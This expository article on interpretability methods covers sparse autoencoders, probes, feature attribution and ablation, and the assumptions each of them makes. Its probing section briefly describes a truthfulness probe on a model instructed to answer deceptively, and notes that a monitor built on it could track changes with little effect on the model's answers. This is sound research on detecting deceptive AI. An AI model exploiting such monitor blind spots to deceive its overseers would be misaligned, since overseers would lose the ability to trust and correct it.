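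Many linear features have survived such tests. The survey's examples include latitude and longitude, truthfulness, political perspective and the state of the Othello board. A finding by Merullo and colleagues (2025), also described in the survey, helps explain the exceptions. Relations between words that often occur together in the training text, such as a country and its capital, tended to be linear, while relations between rarer pairs, such as a company and its chief executive, did not.

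The best-known theoretical arguments for linearity apply only to the last layer, where the model computes its scores for the next token by a linear map. Experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues treat the reason as an open problem. A researcher who trains an SAE on a middle layer therefore can't use these arguments to justify assuming that features there are linear.

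### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE turns the equation $x \approx Dz$ into something a computer can fit. In the standard version, which Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, describe in a stripped-down form without a decoder bias, the encoder computes the strengths and the decoder rebuilds the activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_d .$$

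ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts $W_e$, $D$ and the two bias vectors to minimise

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

over a large collection of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, known as the L1 penalty, charges for the total strength of the active features, and Bereska and colleagues compare it to a budget for which features compete. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions.

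The decoder is the linear representation hypothesis written as a formula. The encoder and the penalty need further assumptions that the hypothesis does not imply. Using the encoder means assuming that one linear map followed by a simple cut-off can find the strengths. Using the penalty means assuming that when two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, the one with the smaller total strength describes the network better.

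### Each encoder can isolate only certain shapes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of SAE encoder limits which concepts a single unit can isolate. A unit represents one concept only if the region of activation space where it fires contains that concept's activations and excludes those of other concepts. The encoder determines what shapes this region can have.

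In a ReLU SAE, unit $i$ fires when $w_i\cdot x + b_i > 0$, where $w_i$ is its row of $W_e$, so it fires for every $x$ on one side of a flat boundary. The unit can isolate a concept only if a single flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. JumpReLU, a popular variant, keeps each unit at zero below a threshold, which moves the boundary but leaves it flat.

A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero instead of using a penalty, so whether a unit fires depends on the other units. In the simplest case, with $k=1$, no biases and encoder vectors of equal length, the unit whose vector makes the smallest angle with $x$ fires, so each unit's region is a wedge that spreads out from the origin. Such a unit can pick out a weak concept lying between two strong ones, which no flat cut could do, but it can't distinguish two concepts that lie in the same direction at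 different distances. TopK also uses the same number of units for every input, which suits the data only if all concepts take up about the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the first prediction on clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. For a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, the best ReLU and JumpReLU units reached an F1 score of 1, meaning no misses and no false alarms. For a cluster near the origin that no straight line could separate, the scores never exceeded 0.5. A unit that fired on every point in the cluster would score 0.5 if two thirds of its firings were false alarms. TopK did only moderately well on both clusters.

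To test the prediction about dimensions, they placed five clusters of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of the variation in a cluster only when $k$ exceeded that cluster's dimension. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached 80% for nearly all the clusters, because they can activate more units for some inputs than for others.

They also designed a new encoder, SpaDE, whose units respond to an activation's distance from learned reference points. It scored 1 on both clusters in the plane. On activations from the vision model DINOv2 for ten classes of image, its units also best matched single classes. SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and they built it for exactly the two difficulties they tested. They do not present it as the best SAE for all purposes.

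| SAE type | When a unit fires | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | Its own weighted sum passes a threshold | Concepts that one flat cut separates from the rest |
| TopK | Its value is among the $k$ largest | Concepts at different angles, with similar numbers of dimensions |
| SpaDE | The activation is close enough to its reference point, relative to the others | Concepts that distance separates |

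If an SAE has no unit for a concept, the network may lack the concept, or it may store the concept in a shape that this SAE's encoder can't isolate. Training a second type of SAE on the same activations is an easy way to check for the second possibility.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

A small calculation shows how the penalty can hide structure even when the SAE reconstructs everything perfectly. Suppose a network places the seven weekdays evenly around a circle of radius 1, in calendar order:

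$$x_j = \big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{7}\big), \qquad j = 0,\dots,6 .$$

One dictionary has seven directions, each pointing at one day. It reconstructs every day exactly by setting that day's feature to 1 and the others to 0, so the L1 penalty is 1 per day. An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce this code. The dot product between neighbouring days is about 0.62, so a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2.66\,D_j\cdot x - 1.66)$ outputs 1 for its own day and 0 for the others.

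Another dictionary has four directions, which point both ways along the two axes: $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. It also reconstructs every day exactly, at a cost equal to the sizes of the two coordinates added together. The average cost is

$$\frac{1}{7}\sum_{j=0}^{6}\Big(\big|\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{7}\big| + \big|\sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{7}\big|\Big) \approx 1.27 .$$

Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, but the seven-day dictionary has the lower penalty. No dictionary that reconstructs the points exactly can have a lower one. Vectors that sum to a point at distance 1 from the origin must have a total length of at least 1, and the total is exactly 1 only when they all point toward that point.

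Someone reading the winning dictionary one feature at a time will find an easily labelled feature for each day of the week. But the codes for any two different days are equally far apart, so they don't place Tuesday nearer to Monday than to Friday. The order of the days is preserved only in the angles between the seven directions, which a list of labels doesn't include. The four-direction dictionary makes the circle easy to see, but each of its features would fire for three or four days and look polysemantic.

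If the network used the whole circle, a point halfway between two days would incur a penalty of about 1.11 with seven directions, but only 1 if the dictionary had another direction pointing at it. The penalty would therefore favor dividing one continuous quantity into more and more directions. If the network only ever uses seven points, adding directions would not lower the penalty, and the seven-day dictionary omits only the order of the days.

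### Circles and curves in real models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange days of the week and months in circles. They expected SAEs to break a circle into many similar directions, for the reason the calculation illustrates, so they grouped the SAE directions by similarity and plotted what each group reconstructed together.

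They count a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if it is not a combination of simpler ones. If latitude and longitude vary independently, for instance, two one-dimensional features describe a location just as well. A set of dog breeds also reduces to simpler features if each breed has its own direction and no two are active together. Neither reduction works for a feature whose values lie on a circle, because each coordinate constrains the other and both are usually nonzero.

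To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. The researchers then moved the activation's position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 of 49, about as many as guessing would, so a model can have such a structure without being able to calculate with it.

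These circles contradict the claim that every feature is a single direction, but each lies in a plane, and a linear map can read both coordinates in that plane. Engels and colleagues therefore call them linear in one sense but not in another. The hypothesis still holds if its parts can be planes or other small subspaces, but then it's less clear that a single SAE feature is a meaningful unit.

Whether the model uses the space between the days is a separate question. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" fell slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that the model represents time as continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small, at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very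 rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

They also had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt expressed doubt between two days, the activation moved towards the centre and stayed close to the line from the centre to one day.

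Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Their evidence on time and uncertainty is strong for this one concept. They also argue that the model's computation changes little near each day and quickly between days, but this argument is weaker. They acknowledge that the scores of the weekday tokens account for much of that pattern, and that researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity marks the activations a model normally produces.

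So seven directions may describe weekdays better than the circle suggested, provided that the description also includes their order. But years, temperatures and colours are continuous, unlike weekdays. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B represents such concepts along smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. Moving an activation along a manifold changed the model's answers gradually. That alone doesn't prove that the representation is continuous, because Gupta and colleagues also got gradual changes for weekdays when they intervened near the output, but abrupt ones when they intervened early in the model.

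Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. The SAE can capture the manifold with a small, fixed group of features that span the subspace it lies in, as the four axis directions do for the weekday circle. It can shatter the manifold into pieces, with one feature for each, as the seven-day dictionary does. Or it can dilute the manifold across many overlapping features, so that no small group of them is enough to capture it.

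They trained five types of SAE on the model's residual stream and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. All of them diluted the manifolds. To represent calendar years, most SAEs had some features for the decade and others that fired once every ten years, for a particular last digit. The reconstruction preserved the curve, but no single feature's label would reveal it. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that dilution could also explain why SAEs trained twice on the same data learn different dictionaries, since a curve can be divided among features in many equally good ways.

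It is sometimes possible to work out which features represent the same concept. For colours, days and temperatures, Bhalla and colleagues could tell which features belonged together from how often they fired together or excluded one another, even where the features' directions gave no clear grouping. They tested only three features for each concept, and they describe the approach as a workaround until someone designs a method for finding curves directly.

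### Concepts inside other concepts

Hierarchies cause a different difficulty. Earlier work that Costa and colleagues build on suggests that the direction for a general concept is perpendicular to the directions for its special cases, which overlap with each other. Suppose "mammal" has direction $p$, and "dog" and "cat" have directions $c_{\text{dog}}$ and $c_{\text{cat}}$ that are perpendicular to $p$ but have a dot product of 0.6 with each other. A text about a dog might produce $x = 2p + c_{\text{dog}}$.

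An encoder that uses the dictionary's own directions as its reading vectors gets 2 for "mammal", 1 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat", although there is no cat. A bias of $-0.8$ would suppress the false reading for "cat" here. But if the dog feature were twice as strong, that reading would be 1.2, higher than for a real cat of strength 1. In an example this small, separate reading vectors could solve the problem, as $(1,-1)$ did for cats and happiness, but they can't remove all interference once there are more features than dimensions.

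Costa and colleagues replaced the encoder with a procedure called matching pursuit, which finds features one at a time. It picks the direction with the largest dot product with $x$, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats on what remains. In the example, it first picks "mammal" and subtracts $2p$, which leaves $c_{\text{dog}}$. "Dog" now scores 1 and "cat" 0.6, so it picks "dog". Nothing remains after that subtraction, so "cat" is left out of the code.

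On synthetic data with a known hierarchy, this SAE was the only one tested that recovered both the overlaps within a level and the separation between levels. In models that process images and captions together, it also found structure common to both that standard SAEs missed. The results on real models are more informative, because the synthetic data had the structure the method was built for.

Matching pursuit keeps the equation $x = Dz$ and drops only the assumption that one linear step can find $z$. Its success is therefore evidence against linear reading but not against the idea of sparse sums. It doesn't show whether the network's later layers can read these features, since a layer starts with a linear map, as a standard encoder does.

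### Independence between neighbouring positions

The SAE's loss also treats every token as if it had nothing to do with the tokens around it. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, trace this to the penalty. Minimising squared error plus an L1 penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable codes under the prior

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_n) \propto \exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{n}\|z_t\|_1\Big) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} e^{-\lambda\|z_t\|_1},$$

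where $z_t$ is the whole code at position $t$ and $\|z_t\|_1$ is its total strength. A probability that splits into a product like this describes independent quantities. The linear representation hypothesis itself takes no position on the matter, because it concerns one activation at a time.

Vision transformers cut an image into square patches, which play the role of tokens. Shuffling the patches' activations would not change a standard SAE's loss. But neighbouring patches are often related, as a patch of grass usually lies next to more grass. Mencattini and colleagues confirmed that in DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image did.

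Standard SAEs often split such a region among several features, or leave holes in it. Mencattini and colleagues built an alternative that adds two codes for each patch. Training encourages one to agree with neighbouring patches and the other to capture local detail such as edges. For a TopK SAE on DINOv2, the F1 score of the best feature for each labelled class rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of a linear probe's. Reconstruction got worse, mostly in fine detail.

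Part of this improvement comes from how they measured it. The labels are human outlines of objects and surfaces, which are mostly connected regions, so a method that favours connected regions has an advantage whether or not the network's features are shaped that way. Their synthetic tests are less open to this objection, because the true features were known and the data did not come from the model's own prior. In those tests, the new method recovered concepts better in an average of 96% of comparisons.

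### Agreement between models

We would have little reason to expect different networks to share sparse sums of directions if these were just an artefact of SAEs. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared 30 representations from language models, image models and models that handle both. Using captioned photographs, they found each item's ten nearest neighbours in every representation and measured how much the neighbours overlapped between models. They then repeated the comparison with SAE codes in place of the original activations.

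Agreement was usually higher for the sparse codes, especially between a text model and an image model. The researchers also found the best match between the models' features and compared the resulting correlation with the correlation after shuffling the items. The real correlation was thousands of standard deviations higher.

Despite its impressive numbers, the shuffling test only rules out the possibility that two models' features are unrelated, which was never likely for models that represent the same photographs and captions. The rise in agreement is better evidence, because the SAE could easily have lost information that the models shared. But some of the gain may come from removing what is common to all inputs. Bangachev and colleagues discarded features that fired on over 10% of items, and found that merely subtracting each model's average activation raised agreement for every pair.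 Two other caveats are that their largest models had 4 billion parameters and that SAEs can find interpretable-looking features even in networks with random weights.

The result is evidence that sparse codes describe what different models have in common better than raw activations do, but it doesn't show whether the models encode information as directions or curves. If two models each arranged the weekdays in a circle and an SAE split both circles into seven pieces, every occurrence of Monday would have other Mondays as its neighbours in both models, and the models would appear to agree just as well as if they had used directions.

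## Assumptions in reading without intervening: probes and feature attribution

An SAE is meant to describe everything in an activation, but researchers often have a narrower question. They might use a probe to check whether a layer contains one particular property, or feature attribution to find which parts of the input mattered for an output. Neither method changes anything inside the network, so the results of both are easy to over-interpret.

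### From decoding to use

Suppose a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether each word is a noun, and is right 97% of the time on new sentences. A researcher might conclude that whether a word is a noun can be decoded from this layer, that the network represents this information there, or that the network uses this representation to predict the next word. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs its own assumption.

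The claim about decoding assumes that the probe's accuracy comes from the activations, not from the probe learning the task itself or from something that merely correlates with the label. The claim about representation also assumes that the probe picks up information that the rest of the network could pick up in the same form. The claim about use assumes that later layers read this information and that the output depends on it.

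Neuroscientists make the same inference when they decode what a person is seeing from a brain scan. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call it the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false, because researchers rarely know which information a decoder uses. For instance, decoders recover the direction of motion better from the primary visual cortex than from V5/MT+, even though most cells in V5/MT+ encode motion and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to it. The decoders seem to benefit from a bias in the cells' responses that has little to do with how either area encodes motion. A probe on a transformer will likewise use any difference between the classes that reduces its errors.

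Ritchie and colleagues define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, similarly requires that the activations carry information about a property and that the system use this information for its task. Harding adds that the activations must be able to misrepresent the property, as when a network registers a verb as a noun and makes an error as a result. Two later accounts, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) and *Representation in large language models* (2025), omit this last condition. Under Harding's definition and that of Ritchie and colleagues, a probe alone can't show that a network represents anything, because the network must also use the information. Many machine-learning papers use "represents" more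 loosely, to mean only that a simple probe can find the information.

### When the probe does the work

The activations in an early layer usually still identify the word they came from. A powerful enough probe could therefore memorise which words are nouns and score well even if the network had never distinguished nouns from verbs. This is why the probe's capacity (the range of functions it can learn) matters.

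Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the problem. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 as the real parts of speech, so that a given word had the same tag wherever it occurred. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe and a small neural network were almost equally accurate but differed greatly in selectivity:

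| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but their selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

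*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its random tag never changes, so the best possible model for the control task only memorises. The paper also argues for using the most accurate probe available, since a less accurate one underestimates the information present. That is reasonable for measuring how much information the activations contain, but the original sentence contains at least as much. Researchers usually want to know whether the network has made the information easier to extract, which requires some limit on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how short a message could convey the labels to someone who has the activations. A complicated probe makes the message longer, so the score penalises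 complexity.

The control task assumes that only the probe can learn the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that has the language model itself produce the tag. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. High accuracy on a control task may therefore reflect what the model contributes as well as what the probe memorises.

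Probes can also use shortcuts other than memorising words, and a control has to match the shortcut available in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes scored higher than this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Position alone therefore does not explain the probes' scores, but this control does not test for other shortcuts.

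### Removing what a probe finds

A perfectly selective probe would still leave open whether the network uses the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, addressed this by deleting the property and watching what happened. They trained a linear probe and removed the part of each activation that it read. For a probe with a single weight vector $w$ of length 1, this means replacing an activation $h$ with

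$$h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w .$$

They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the procedure until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for BERT, which has 768-dimensional activations and predicted about 94% of words correctly before they removed any directions.

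| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
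| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Coarse parts of speech are the clearest example of information the model uses, because random removal did little harm and targeted removal did a lot. Phrase boundaries seem to be present but unused, since probes found them far more often than guessing would, but deleting them did no damage. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical dependency as important, but that result is much weaker than the fall from 94% to 7% suggests, because removing 738 of 768 directions destroys nearly everything, and random removal did almost as much harm.

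Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance. Six properties are too few to establish a general rule, but the phrase boundaries alone show that decodable information can go unused. That result depends on the task, however. In the table, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

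Amnesic probing assumes that deleting what linear probes can find deletes the property. A network might store the property in a form that linear probes miss, so a deletion that does no harm would not show that the property is unused. The deletion may also remove correlated properties. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for the coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency, so the deletion had removed more than dependency.

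*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) finds the same gap between decoding and use in two-layer transformers trained to close nested brackets correctly. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, but ablating the directions they used hardly affected accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random attention link lowered it by 1.4. However, further tests indicated that the probed directions help determine where the attention goes, so it would be too strong to call them unused.

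In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked SAE features once by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights and once by how strongly they influenced the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one. Ablating 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones. The larger effect of the shared features is expected, because they were selected partly for their influence. A more informative result is that ablating the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading nearly five times as much as ablating the shared ones, while changing fewer answers. A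 monitor built on this probe could therefore react to changes that have little effect on what the model does.

Probes can also fail on activations that affect the model's output. In vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that patching the middle-layer activations of image patches containing objects changed the predicted count, although probes could barely decode the count from them. In the last layer, probes decoded the count well from the same image patches, but patching their activations had no effect. A likely explanation is that each image patch in the middle layers holds part of the total, and attention combines these parts later. A failed probe may therefore only mean that the researcher tested for the wrong property.

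### Probes on new combinations of concepts

Using a probe on new data requires a further assumption, that concepts will occur together there much as they did in training. Take three concepts with perpendicular directions $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ of length 1. Every training text contains either concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, and a researcher builds a probe for concept 1 by subtracting the averages of the two groups:

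$$w = (a_1+a_2)-(a_2+a_3) = a_1-a_3 .$$

Texts with concept 1 score 1 and the others score −1, so the probe classifies its training data perfectly. But it measures concept 1 minus concept 3. A new text that contains both concepts scores 0, halfway between "present" and "absent". A deception probe could fail this way if, for example, all the honest examples in its training data were about one topic.

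More varied training texts would solve the problem here, because $a_1$ alone reads concept 1 without interference. If the network placed the three directions in a plane, more varied texts would not solve it, because three features in two dimensions unavoidably interfere to some extent.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, studied this harder case on synthetic activations, each the sum of a few directions from a known dictionary. They withheld some combinations of concepts from training and tested on those. With up to 500 concepts, a linear probe on the activations was right 83% of the time. Classical sparse coding reached 92%. It learns a dictionary and searches for the best sparse code for each activation separately, instead of using a trained encoder. Given the true dictionary, the same search reached about 97%, so the activations did contain the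 information.

SAEs offered no consistent advantage over probing the activations directly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attributed this mainly to the SAE's dictionary of learned directions, many of which were wrong. When they kept that dictionary but replaced the encoder with the separate search, the results barely improved. With thousands of concepts, sparse coding also had trouble learning the right directions and did worse than the linear probe.

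These failures have so far been shown only on synthetic data, where activations are constructed as sparse sums of directions. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, the linear probe 95.6% and the SAE 94.6%. But those tests did not withhold any combinations, and no public benchmark for natural language does. It is unknown how often probes on real models fail for this reason.

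### Baselines and additive scores

Feature attribution starts from the input instead of the activations. SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most popular methods, both compare the actual input $x$ with a baseline $b$, which stands for the input's being absent. Both then divide the difference in output among the individual inputs, so that the scores $\phi_j$ add up to it:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-f(b).$$

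SHAP does this with Shapley values, which come from game theory. It switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, notes how much each switch changes the output, and averages over every possible order. With two inputs there are two orders, so the score of the first input is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[f(x_1,b_2)-f(b_1,b_2)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(x_1,x_2)-f(b_1,x_2)\big].$$

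Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual values, and adds up each input's effect along the way.

The scores for $f = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, where the output is 1, depend on the baseline, which defines what it means for an input to be "absent". With the baseline $(0,0)$, switching on one input leaves the output at 0, and then switching on the other raises it to 1. Each input comes second in half the orders, so each receives 0.5. With the baseline $(1,0)$, $x_1$ already has its actual value, so switching it on changes nothing. It receives 0 and $x_2$ receives 1. Integrated gradients gives these same scores for each baseline.

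The baseline is often all black for an image and the average of each column for tabular data. SHAP usually averages over many baselines drawn from the training data. If all four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally common in the example, each input receives 0.375, and the total is 0.75 because the average output is already 0.25.

When inputs depend on each other, one must also choose how to fill in a missing input. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, either both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs $x_1$. If SHAP fills in a missing input without regard to the other, then at $(1,1)$ it attributes 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. But this involves running the model on inputs such as $(0,1)$, which never occur. If SHAP instead infers the missing value from the one that is present, it attributes 0.25 to each, although the model does not use $x_2$. The first version is better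 for finding out what the model computes, and the second describes which inputs carry information about its output.

### What attribution scores cannot reveal

People often use these scores to predict what would happen if an input changed. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether increasing some input would help. In a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

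Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the actual output and the (average) baseline output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one function per input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

The theorem also assumes two things about the setting. First, the input can vary around its current value, and some of the baseline lies outside the range of variation that the user cares about. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks easily meet the second condition.

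Now suppose a user tries to work out from the score alone whether the output rises or falls as an input increases. Let sensitivity be the probability of correctly detecting a rise, and specificity the probability of correctly detecting a fall, each for the model on which the user does worst. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both, which already meets this limit.

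One input is enough to see why. Completeness then forces the score to be $f(x)-f(b)$, whatever the method. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and compare

$$A(x)=|2x-1| \quad\text{and}\quad B(x)=1-|2x-1| .$$

$A$ equals 1 at both points and $B$ equals 0 at both, so the input's score is zero in each model. But near $x=1$, a small increase in $x$ raises $A$ and lowers $B$. Changing what a model does far from the input can give the input any score without affecting the model's behaviour nearby. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because if a model depends on only one of them, that input must receive the same score as it would in a one-input model.

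This is a worst-case result, and training might not produce the awkward models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked the scores against what the networks did when an input changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment, both at predicting which way to change an input and at detecting whether it mattered. Simpler methods based on the slope of the output near the input sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing. (Some attribution maps even look plausible for networks with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes.)

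Despite the theorem, there are still ways to learn how a model responds to changes in its inputs. If the model is linear, the scores show this. For sufficiently small changes, the slope is reliable by definition. For larger ones, a user can run the model on changed inputs. For example, a user might want to detect whether altering an input by up to 5% can move the output by at least 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, then under a formula from Bilodeau and colleagues, five random trials find such an effect at least 92% of the time. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, and for ten inputs it is roughly 20,000.

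### Attribution as the answer to a stated question

A defender of attribution can reply that the theorem tests the scores for something they were not designed to do. The scores divide up the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline. Once the user has stated the baseline and the rule for dividing, exactly one set of scores is correct.

This defence works well for $f=x_1x_2$ and the baseline $(1,0)$. Only the second input changes between $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so it should get all the credit for the change in output. The first input's score of 0 is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the first input doesn't matter, since setting that input to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

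The baseline $(0,0)$ is less favourable because the product stays at 0 unless both inputs change, so the equal split reflects a rule of fairness more than a fact about the model. The average $(x_1+x_2)/2$ also gives each input 0.5 at $(1,1)$, but setting one input to 0 halves the average and reduces the product to 0. Even a user who knows the baseline and the rule can't tell from the scores which of these two models they have.

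That loss comes from the additive split, and scoring groups of features instead of single features can avoid it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes this approach and proves that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. In the example, a single score of 1 for the pair would show that the two inputs work only together. The user then has to find the right groups, which is difficult with thousands of inputs.

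Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues more broadly that approximate explanations can support scientific knowledge if researchers state their limits and test them empirically. For instance, a medical model's attribution scores might suggest a biological mechanism that an experiment could test. In that role, a misleading score leads to a wasted experiment. But Oh explicitly excludes methods that perform no better than random attribution, so this defence does not cover using SHAP to advise the loan applicant unless someone has first checked that its scores predict how that model responds.

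## Assumptions in intervening: ablation, circuits and causal abstraction

Probes and attribution scores cannot establish that a network uses a piece of information, so researchers often turn to ablation and patching. If changing an activation changes the output, the activation influenced the output in that run. To draw a conclusion about how the network normally works, researchers must also assume that they changed only the component in question, that the network can sensibly process the replacement value, and that other components did not compensate for the change.

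### Two units that can each do the whole job

Suppose two hidden units, $u_1$ and $u_2$, both equal 1 when a sentence mentions a city and 0 when it doesn't. The network's output is

$$y=\min(1,\;u_1+u_2),$$

so either unit is sufficient. On a sentence about Paris, both units are 1 and so is $y$. Setting $u_1$ to 0 leaves $y$ at 1, and so does setting $u_2$ to 0. A researcher who ablates one unit at a time will declare both irrelevant, although setting both to 0 brings $y$ down to 0.

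Patching can lead to the opposite conclusion. The researcher starts from a sentence without a city, where $y=0$, and inserts the value that $u_1$ had on the Paris sentence. The output rises to 1, so $u_1$ seems fully responsible, as does $u_2$ under the same test. The results differ because removing a unit tests whether it is necessary while everything else stays in place, whereas inserting it tests whether it is sufficient. If the output were $\max(0,\,u_1+u_2-1)$, which needs both units, removing either one would reduce the output to 0, and inserting either one alone would leave it at 0.

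Ablating components in pairs would reveal the redundancy here. But 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and the researcher doesn't know in advance how many components perform the same function.

Compensation is a slightly different problem. Let $c$ be 1 if the sentence mentions a city, and suppose $u_2$ is a backup for $u_1$, with $u_2=\max(0,\,c-u_1)$. In a normal run $u_1$ is 1 and $u_2$ is 0, so $u_1$ alone produces the output. When the researcher ablates $u_1$, $u_2$ rises to 1 and the output stays the same. Holding $u_2$ at its normal value of 0 during the ablation exposes the backup, because $y$ then falls to 0. In the redundant network, where $u_2$ is already 1, holding it fixed would make no difference.

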